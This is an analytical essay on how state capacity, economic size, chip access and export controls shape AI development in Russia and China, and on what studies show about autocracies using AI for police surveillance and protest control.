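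In early 2025 Yandex acknowledged that it had adapted its YandexGPT 5 Pro model from an Alibaba one. 凤凰网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russian AI, reports that in Yandex's own tests the newer YandexGPT 5.1 Pro matches high-end commercial models on over 60% of tasks specific to Russian. The commentary also cites a ranking by the investment firm a16z that places Yandex's browser, with its Alice AI assistant, among the world's ten most popular AI products on mobile phones, with 71 million monthly users. Sanctions helped Yandex reach that position by driving out Western competitors.

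In November 2026, Putin told Sber's annual AI conference that Russia must avoid a situation in which someone else "presses a button" and everything stops working, according to state news agency Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes a law Russia has passed that puts domestic models under state control.

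### Chips, engineers and drones

Russia was short of compute before the invasion, when Russian and Chinese companies could both buy Nvidia chips legally. Yandex, Russia's most capable technology company, had three supercomputers running by 2021, with 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips in total. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, bought around 10,000 Nvidia chips that year.

After the invasion, the United States and its allies restricted chip exports to Russia, and Nvidia stopped selling there. 凤凰网 reports that Russia's leading supercomputers all predate the main tightening of sanctions. The fastest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in November 2021 and has since fallen out of the top 100. The ranking somewhat overstates Russia's decline, because many companies don't submit their newest machines, and a Russian company with smuggled chips would have good reason not to.

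Some AI chips still reach Russia through smuggling. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Such servers normally hold eight AI chips each, so the shipments may have contained nearly 8,900 chips. That is more than twice as many as Yandex's three supercomputers have, and the chips are of a newer generation. A single dealer could therefore have supplied enough chips to train a respectable model, though leading American and Chinese developers now use far larger clusters. Smugglers also charge more, offer no technical support and may lose their supplier at any time.

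Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, also found that the industry depends on imported chips and that most of the companies are not under sanctions. Kontur supports stronger sanctions, so it has an interest in showing that they matter and are incomplete. Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) reports that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer that Russia isn't supposed to be able to buy. Ukrainian investigators say that no human chose the drone's final target. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, contrasts this weapon with Russia's struggles in the wider AI race. A small model that recognises vehicles needs very little compute, so a state can use AI in war even if its AI is far from the frontier.

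Engineers are harder to replace than goods that can be smuggled. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left that year and not returned. That figure covers every kind of IT work, and about 80% of those who left still worked for Russian companies, so the immediate loss was smaller than the total. People had been leaving for better pay long before the war, but the invasion and the call-up of reservists that September gave them much more urgent reasons to leave than corruption did.

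Two months into the war, Bendett (2022) warned in *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* that the effects of sanctions and emigration could last for years. *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος* (Νιάκα, 2026), a Greek news report, still lists restricted access to chips and the departure of specialists among the main obstacles, along with high military spending. Putin has also called shortages of power and grid capacity a bottleneck in the technology race, though he was speaking of the race in general and not only of Russia (Vesti.ru, *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ*).

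In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services came back quickly, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex permanently lost about 3% of its cloud customers' affected data.

The direct harm to AI was probably modest, since much of that capacity would have served ordinary websites and businesses. Even if AI had used all of it, losing 11% of compute would have set AI development back by about a month, according to the earlier formula. The indirect harm may be greater. Companies will have to spread out their equipment, protect it and keep spare capacity, and they will have to turn to smugglers again to replace any AI chips that burned.

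### Before and after 2022

Russia combines elite corruption, oil and gas income, sanctions and war, so its weakness in AI could have several causes. Comparing its position before and after the invasion helps separate them a little.

| | Around the start of the war | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Large open-weight model | YaLM, 100 billion parameters (June 2022) | GigaChat 3 Ultra, 702 billion parameters (November 2025) |
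| World rank of fastest listed supercomputer | 19th (2021) | Outside the top 100 (2026) |
| Yandex | Listed in New York, led by its co-founder | Russian business in the hands of domestic investors |
| Transparency International score | 29 (2021) | 22 (2025) |

Yandex released YaLM four months after the invasion but trained it on 800 chips from before the war. It was briefly one of the largest models anyone could download, but OpenAI had finished GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, two years earlier, and Google had announced a model with 540 billion in April 2022. Russia was therefore already well behind the frontier, and neither the full-scale war nor the sanctions that followed can explain that gap.

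Elite corruption is a possible explanation for Russia's failure to do better in language models, because Durov's departure, the takeover of VKontakte's parent and Rosnano's losses all came before the invasion of Ukraine. But in 2022 Russia was still in the second rank, ahead of most countries, including many with far less corruption.

The change since 2022 is harder to judge, and the models alone don't show a collapse. YaLM came two years after GPT-3 and was smaller, whereas GigaChat 3 Ultra came 11 months after DeepSeek V3, the Chinese model it resembles. The gap was shorter partly because Chinese developers now publish designs that others can copy. But DeepSeek V3 was no longer a frontier model by late 2025, so Russia's true lag was longer than 11 months.

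A fall in rank wouldn't prove that the war was responsible either. Nearly every country has fallen further behind the United States and China since 2022, including Germany and Japan, which have little corruption, legal access to chips and no war at home. Estimating the war's effect would require comparing Russia's decline with that of similar countries over the same years, and no country is similar enough to Russia to make the estimate precise.

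Corruption in Russia also got worse after 2022, partly because of the war, so it is hard to tell from timing alone how much of the damage since then came from each. Russia's score on the Corruption Perceptions Index fell by seven points in four years, which Transparency International Russia links to growing government secrecy about spending and procurement since the invasion. Sanctions may also increase corruption, since companies that rely on smuggled chips have to deal with middlemen and hide their accounts.

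Better evidence could come if the war and the sanctions ended while the same people stayed in power. Russian companies could then buy chips openly and hire from abroad. If founders still kept their businesses elsewhere and engineers stayed away, elite corruption would be a much more convincing explanation.

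## Size, chips and alliances as rival explanations

Economic size and access to chips offer a simpler explanation than corruption for Russia's weakness in AI. Russia's economy is less than an eighth the size of China's, and the United States will not sell it advanced chips. Similar reasoning covers most other countries. On this view, a country needs a huge economy to pay for frontier AI, and either good relations with the countries that make advanced chips or enough industry to manage without those countries. The quality of its bureaucracy would matter little, because good officials can't make a small country large or turn an adversary of the United States into an ally.

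### What a frontier developer spends

The final training run is a fairly small part of the cost of developing an advanced AI model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4. These estimates count only electricity and wear on the hardware during the run. Developers also pay for researchers, experiments and abandoned versions. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up less than half of research computing budgets at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

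Data centres cost far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an upfront cost of $38 billion for a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment. Another Epoch AI estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling. Each year, a leading developer now spends about the cost of one such data centre on compute. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. According to its stock market filing, the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

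The table shows three of these costs as a share of each country's GDP, using approximate 2024 figures at market exchange rates. It uses $500 million as the cost of a training run.

| Country | GDP | One training run | One-gigawatt data centre | Anthropic's compute plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $18.7 trillion | 0.003% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Russia | $2.2 trillion | 0.02% | 1.7% | 26% |
| UAE | $540 billion | 0.09% | 7.0% | 105% |
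| Singapore | $550 billion | 0.09% | 6.9% | 103% |

Any of the four could pay for a training run, but only China could build several large data centres without much strain. The last column overstates the burden, since Anthropic will presumably spread its spending over several years and customers will pay for much of it. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of a data centre, spread over the life of its equipment, at about $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the gigawatt, which is 1.6% of Emirati GDP. Russia spends around 7% of its GDP on its armed forces, and the state investment funds of Abu Dhabi and Singapore each hold more than a year's national output. The cost therefore makes frontier AI a very serious commitment for Russia, the UAE and Singapore, but doesn't rule it out.

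Electricity is harder to obtain by saving money. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts of data centres would use electricity equal to about a quarter of Japan's generation, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. That is less than 3% of China's generation. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of land and power.

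### Capable states without frontier models

Singapore shows that state capacity doesn't guarantee control of advanced AI. It ranks first in the world for government effectiveness, but its national language model, SEA-LION, adapts foreign open-weight models, including one from Alibaba. Denmark also has one of the world's best administrations, but its leading AI supercomputer, Gefion, opened in 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia chips, about a seventh of the number High-Flyer had bought in China three years earlier.

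Both countries are small, so they fit the argument from size. Japan fits it less well. It has an economy of about $4 trillion, an able civil service and strong universities, and as a close American ally it can buy advanced chips. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost it less than 1% of GDP. Yet Japan has no model near the frontier, and its best-known technology investor, SoftBank, has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. An alliance with the United States may even weaken a country's incentive to build its own models, because friendly countries can usually rent the best American ones.

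Size could still be decisive if a $4 trillion economy is too small and only the two largest economies qualify, but any threshold between Germany's GDP and China's would also fit the facts. The European Union is a better test because its combined economy is about as large as China's, and it has no frontier model either. Its 27 governments have separate budgets, and most of their taxes and spending are national. This suggests that a large economy helps more when one authority, or one deep capital market, can concentrate resources. Having such an authority is close to what state capacity means.

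It is harder to tell whether capacity is necessary. Only the United States and China have models near the frontier, and neither has a clearly weak administration. But China ranked only 67th of 165 states on the Hanson-Sigman index in 2010, and if capacity made no difference, two countries picked at random would both rank 67th or better about one time in six. The lack of a counterexample is therefore weak evidence that capacity is necessary. There are also few potential counterexamples, because most very large economies have at least average administrations. And if China's level is the minimum, 66 other states reached it in 2010, so reaching it does little to predict which states will build frontier AI.

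### How an AI chip gets made

An advanced AI chip is a package with several parts, and only a few companies can make each of them. One part is the logic die, the silicon that does the calculations. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used logic dies, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other essential equipment comes from the United States and Japan.

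The second main part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data next to the logic die and supplies it quickly. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce nearly all of it. Memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. A factory then mounts the logic die and memory on a base with thousands of fine wires, because slow connections would leave the logic die idle.

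No country makes advanced chips alone, including the United States. But American companies supply designs, software and machines that other countries can't easily replace, which gives the US government leverage over foreign factories. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American export licence if American technology was used to make it. The controls work best when the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate, so American alliances help hold China back.

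The rules have changed often since 2022.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also cover companies with headquarters in China that operate elsewhere |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking equipment, including some foreign-made goods |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules |
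| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their users |

Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) sets out the first two steps in the table, and a later rule from the bureau made the December 2024 changes. The reversal came in the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It capped total shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users and required buyers to document who used the chips (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). In May 2026 the government also confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

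The US government has begun to apply export law to models as well. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces this from a January 2025 framework that sorted countries into three tiers and covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May, before its main obligations took effect. A later government letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Controls this broad would also cover allies, which weakens the case for relying on American models.

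### China under the controls

Legal sales to China have been large at times but never dependable. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the 2025 restriction. After the United States began to allow H200 sales, it approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's interim chief executive did not say why.

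China is short of compute partly because its own government has blocked many chips. The government restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to reduce dependence on American technology, and in November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for its permission to enter the mainland. An H200 calculates about as fast as Nvidia's older H100, the usual unit for comparing compute. The waiting chips equal about two-thirds of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce in 2026.

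That decision may make sense if it gives Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market, but they have a long way to go. The gap between Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 comes from two differences that multiply:

$$\frac{1.5\text{ million chips}}{5.9\text{ million chips}} \times \frac{0.59}{3.9} \approx 0.04$$

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips average about 15% of the computing power of Nvidia's, measured in H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore produces roughly 4% as much total computing power. This estimate is based on the chips' specifications, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is less mature.

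HBM is the immediate bottleneck. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, weaker logic dies become the main problem. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, reached a similar estimate. Even on very generous assumptions about production, it expected the computing power Huawei produces to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

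Smuggling has made up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. This figure combines two estimates. One starts from indictments and press reports of chips diverted from legal supply chains and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the volume each might sell. The two estimates overlap, but the 90% range for the combined figure runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

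Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until the rule of November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that this rule also requires extra licences for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries with a high risk of diversion. The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

All this leaves China with much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site's cost at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, or about $38 billion per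 gigawatt. That is the same as in the United States, although ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that construction is much cheaper in China. Chinese developers lose the construction saving when they buy hardware, because a dollar spent on Huawei's chips buys about 30% of the calculating speed it buys from Nvidia.

The controls can't explain the whole gap, because Chinese companies also have less to spend. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, they would probably have bought fewer than their American rivals did.

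Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. If the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, as it did between 2023 and 2025, a country with 10/72 of the American compute should be $\ln(7.2)/\ln(5)$, or 1.2 years, behind. The measured lag is about seven months. This calculation assumes developers in both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest model, which may be wrong. Distillation from American models, rented compute and better engineering also shorten the lag. On engineering, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points to models that need less compute and software that gets more from weaker chips.

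### Substitution, stockpiling and bargaining

Defenders of the state-capacity argument can reply that the effect of restrictions depends on how well a country responds. China began by replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, according to Epoch AI, though mainly because Nvidia's official sales had paused. The Chinese state helped create the suppliers Huawei now needs. The city of Hefei, for example, was an early backer of CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Few governments could have kept such companies going through years of losses.

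However, the substitution is less complete than it looks, because Huawei's best chip of 2025 used logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Many of these parts came from stocks that Huawei had built up or smuggled in, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Stockpiling gave China time, but it takes foresight and cash more than a capable bureaucracy. Companies did most of it, much as High-Flyer did when it bought Nvidia chips before the controls began.

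The Chinese government has probably achieved the most through bargaining. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. The two governments then agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended, for a year, a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A year later President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a suspected chip smuggler, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

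Chinese pressure was one reason for American leniency, and Nvidia's lobbying may have been another. Its chief executive had lobbied for months for H200 sales to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export control agency pressed his staff to approve them faster.

Bargaining power depends on size as well as skill. Singapore's officials are at least as able as China's, but Singapore has no supply of rare earths to withhold, and its market matters less to Nvidia. A weak state with rich mineral deposits might also lack leverage, because it couldn't track who was buying its exports or stop smuggling. China could use rare earths as leverage because it had both the industry and an administration able to license the trade.

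### When wealth is part of the effect

Good government may have produced some of the wealth that appears to be the better explanation. Wealth would then be a mediator, a step through which state capacity affects AI. It could instead be a confounder, which causes both. If Qatar's gas pays for well-trained officials and also for data centres, capacity and AI will rise together even if the officials contribute nothing. In that case, researchers should control for wealth by comparing equally rich countries.

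A mediator is a step between cause and result. If competent officials help a country grow rich, and its companies then spend that wealth on AI, the officials did contribute. Comparing only equally rich countries removes this contribution from the estimate. Two equations make the problem clearer:

$$W = \theta C + u \qquad\qquad A = \beta C + \gamma W + v$$

Here $C$ is state capacity, $W$ is wealth, $A$ is the amount of AI, and $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else. Capacity raises wealth by $\theta$, wealth raises AI by $\gamma$, and capacity also has a direct effect on AI of $\beta$. Capacity's total effect on AI is therefore $\beta + \gamma\theta$, but a regression that controls for wealth estimates only $\beta$.

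Controlling for current GDP could hide a large effect of state capacity. Hanson and Sigman link early capacity to later income with a $\theta$ of 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 80% more GDP per person for each point on their index. Suppose for illustration that this link is causal, that compute rises in proportion to GDP ($\gamma = 1$), and that officials have no direct effect on AI ($\beta = 0$). One more point of capacity would then eventually give a country about 80% more compute, but the estimated effect of capacity would be zero in a regression that controlled for current GDP.

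This problem is worse because statisticians measure GDP better than they measure state capacity. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute some of the effect of the poorly measured one to the better-measured one. Among the ten autocracies compared earlier, the correlation between capacity and AI use fell from 0.37 to −0.09 after adjusting for wealth. That adjustment was reasonable for Qatar and the UAE, where much of the wealth came from oil and gas. It was probably too large for Singapore, which has no oil and became rich under an unusually competent government.

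Population is different, because good officials do little to change it in the short run. Singapore has about six million people, so its GDP is only 3% of China's despite very high incomes. But population alone didn't make China a great economic power. In 1994 China already had 1.2 billion people, yet its economy, in the dollars of the time, was only about as large as Singapore's is now. The growth since then made its AI industry affordable. Government competence contributed to that growth, along with market reforms, foreign investment and the ease of catching up from a low base, but researchers disagree about how much each mattered.

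A fairer test would control for how rich countries were before their institutions had time to affect growth. For example, researchers could test whether state capacity, income or population in 1990 best predicts AI compute today. This would avoid treating later growth as a rival explanation to the institutions that may have helped produce it. Some confounding would remain, because countries that were well run in 1990 may also have had other lasting advantages, such as good schools or peaceful neighbours.

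## Using AI inside an autocratic state

A state's size and access to chips should matter less for using AI than for building it, because facial recognition runs on cheap hardware and a ministry can run a modest open-weight model on a few servers. The quality of its officials should matter more, because they have to supply the records, check the results and act on them. The best evidence comes from police surveillance systems, which autocracies have been buying for more than a decade.

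### Protest and facial recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether facial recognition helps Chinese police contain unrest. They combined the procurement records from the earlier study of police data and commercial software with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that appeared in news reports between 2014 and 2020. Their first model tests whether police buy more AI after unrest:

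$$A_{i,t+1} = \beta U_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $U_{it}$ is unrest in prefecture $i$ in quarter $t$, and $A_{i,t+1}$ is the amount of facial recognition its police bought in the next quarter. $X_i$ covers traits such as GDP and population, and $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_i$ are period and prefecture fixed effects. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest led police to buy about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition.

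Fast-growing places might have both more unrest and more money for police equipment, so the researchers also used the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from combinations of 18 weather measures and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. The estimate rose to about 0.38 when it was based only on the unrest that these factors predicted. But that figure depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 random divisions was 0.24. The true effect is therefore probably closer to the simple estimate than to 0.38.

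It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that encourages protest had less effect where police already owned more AI:

$$U_{it} = \beta_1 S_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 V_{it} + \beta_3 V_{it}S_{i,t-1} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$V_{it}$ measures how far the weather favours unrest, and $S_{i,t-1}$ is the stock of police AI at the end of the previous quarter. The estimates were 0.92 for $\beta_2$ and −0.23 for $\beta_3$, so a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the same increase cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

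A well-run local government might both buy new technology and give people less to protest about. To check this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The estimate was only −0.04 and not statistically distinguishable from zero, which suggests that police AI itself reduced protest. However, the estimate for police AI is only borderline significant in the main model, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

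The contracts also benefited the companies. Firms whose first police contract followed a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, roughly half of them for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. An autocracy's demand for control can therefore help its AI industry, although the researchers don't claim that these contracts are the main reason for either China's stability or its success in AI.

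Surveillance has not ended protest in China. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, cite China Dissent Monitor records showing that protests and other incidents of dissent have kept rising. This is consistent with the weather results, because there might have been even more protests without the cameras. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, but argue that it doesn't remove the causes, such as unpaid wages and land seizures.

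### Ten threats among a million people

Recognising a known suspect in a crowd is much easier than predicting which ordinary citizen will become a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that the second task creates what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A prediction system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies action. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the regime, while raising it lets more real opponents go undetected.

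They give the example of a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and a system that is 99% accurate. Suppose it identifies 99% of threats correctly and clears 99% of innocent people. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

$$P = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of threats in the population, $s$ is the share of threats that the system catches, and $c$ is the share of innocent people it clears. With $\pi = 0.00001$ and both $s$ and $c$ at 0.99, the system flags nearly all the threats along with about 10,000 innocent people. Only one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat.

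Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". But greater accuracy does change it.

| Accuracy in both directions | Innocent people flagged | Real threats caught | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9.99 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 10.0 | 9% |

At 99.99% accuracy, most flagged people are still innocent, but the police have only about 110 people to investigate. If each case takes an hour, one officer could finish in under three weeks. At 99%, the same work would keep about six officers busy for a year. The weaker version of the dilemma is correct, because any system that makes mistakes involves a trade-off. But the arithmetic doesn't support the stronger version, that better AI can't solve the practical problem.

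Police can also reduce false alarms by checking in stages. If they could check the 10,000 false alarms against independent evidence that was also 99% accurate, about 100 innocent people would remain, the same as with the far better system. Bureaucratic capacity therefore matters, because a state with enough competent investigators can get useful results from a mediocre model if they do the checks properly. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government AI systems, including a Chinese policing platform and Russia's Sfera. They found that human oversight meant little when users didn't follow the procedures, and that this weakness was not confined to autocracies.

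Anastasopoulos and Lian give two better reasons to doubt that accuracy will keep improving. People change their behaviour once they know what the police look for, by leaving their phones at home, using coded language or moving to private chats, so a model trained on last year's protesters may miss this year's. Officials also supply misleading data. Both problems could keep a system far below 99.99% however much compute it has, and its owners might not notice because they can't count the opponents they have missed.

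False alarms also do more political damage to some governments than to others. A regime willing to detain thousands of innocent members of a minority, as China did with Uyghurs in Xinjiang, can set a very low threshold for raising an alarm. The dilemma is worse for a government that relies on the goodwill of the people it watches.

### Red codes in Henan

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Chinese phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code. A red code could bar its holder from public buildings and trains or confine them at home. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. Customers planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and many then found that their codes had turned red.

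According to the official findings in China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 bank customers, 871 of whom were not in the province. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that these 871 had scanned Zhengzhou venue codes that other people had shared. Two senior members of the city's Covid command made the decision, and two other officials and a manager at a city data company carried it out. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) confirms that the aim was to stop people from withdrawing their money.

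The more senior of the two decision-makers lost his party and government posts, and the other received a warning and a demotion. But Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported in July that more depositors' codes had turned red. Many said their codes went back to green as soon as they called the city's hotline.

Officials had given the app false information about people's health, so the problem was not a prediction error, and a more accurate model would have enforced the order just as well. The affair also shows two aspects of state capacity that a national score would combine. Zhengzhou had considerable infrastructural power, since a handful of people could restrict the movement of more than a thousand others. Beijing had less control over how Zhengzhou used that power, and the misuse damaged trust in a system that the central government needed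 to fight the pandemic.

Local officials had reason to cheat because their superiors judged them on keeping order. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the same incentives to corrupt the data that AI learns from. An official who must show that a district is calm may leave out incidents, while one who must show vigilance may exaggerate threats. A leader may trust AI scores on a screen more than a written report, although both depend on the same officials. Saddam Hussein's scientists similarly hid their delays from him.

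AI could also help a ruler catch such cheating. A system that compared health codes with test results and phone locations might have flagged hundreds of people who had red codes but were healthy and far from Zhengzhou. To rely on it, though, the central government would need data that local officials couldn't alter, and auditors whose careers didn't depend on the people they were checking.

### What happens when autocracies import surveillance

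Many autocracies buy surveillance AI from abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

They compared these sales with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to separate demand for surveillance from general demand for high-tech goods. Relative to its other advanced exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the probability by 7 to 10 percentage points, with no similar rise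 in the years before or after.

These governments evidently believe that surveillance AI will help them. But the data come mostly from deal announcements, so they can't show whether anyone installed the systems properly or used them. Only about 5% of the deals have a published value.

Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. The researchers who found this pattern don't claim that the technology caused the decline, since a ruler who wants more control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. In their data, only one of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light buyers. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

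In *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade*, Unver and Ertan (2023) followed countries that imported AI and other advanced technology from the United States or China between 2010 and 2020. For most indicators, they found no significant effect of these imports on the countries' state capacity or technological progress.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a government can buy capacity by buying AI. It isn't conclusive, because national measures of capacity change slowly and may miss an improvement in one police force. The period also ended before governments could use modern language models, which can do a much wider range of office work than facial recognition systems.

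Unver and Ertan looked at AI imports in general and found that imports from China were not associated with democratic decline in the importing countries. This seems to conflict with the findings of Beraja and colleagues, but they looked at imports during unrest. Both studies also found signs of democratic decline among importers of American AI, so something peculiar to Chinese technology is less likely to be responsible.

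### Can AI replace a bureaucracy?

If AI could do the work of a capable administration, weak states would gain the most from it, and existing state capacity would be a poor guide to who can use AI well. China built its surveillance system over decades on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, party officials and community police stations. Carrozza and colleagues argue that a government without such a network can now buy important parts of the system ready-made.

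Economists would ask whether AI and officials are substitutes or complements. Let $Y$ be how well a state carries out its decisions, $A$ its use of AI and $C$ its bureaucratic capacity. The answer depends on the sign of

$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A\,\partial C}$$

AI may help a state less when its officials are already good, which would let weak states catch up, or it may help such a state more, which would widen the gap. To estimate how the effect varies with state capacity, researchers would have to compare strong and weak states that adopted similar systems, and the trade studies don't do this.

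A year after buying facial recognition, Chinese police departments hired fewer officers, but a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. The technology seems to have replaced some patrol work while increasing the need for people who can interpret its output. Weak states usually find it easier to recruit patrol officers than skilled analysts, so this pattern favours states that already have capable administrations.

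Facial recognition also needs a database that links faces to names, so a government with poor identity records can film a crowd and still not know who was in it. Somebody then has to act on the match. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Iran installed cameras to identify women who broke its head-covering rules, but women continued to defy the rules. The cameras could identify offenders, but enforcing an unpopular rule on so many people also required police, courts and public consent. When millions of people protested in January 2026, the regime survived by using extreme violence.

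AI might also strengthen states indirectly, by making their leaders afraid of falling behind. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang 2025) adapts the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory that European rulers built tax offices and administrations because they needed to fight wars. Wang argues that competition over AI now pushes governments to get better at raising resources, directing industry, delivering public goods such as research networks, and gathering information. On this theory, leaders invest more in these capacities when they perceive sharper rivalry.

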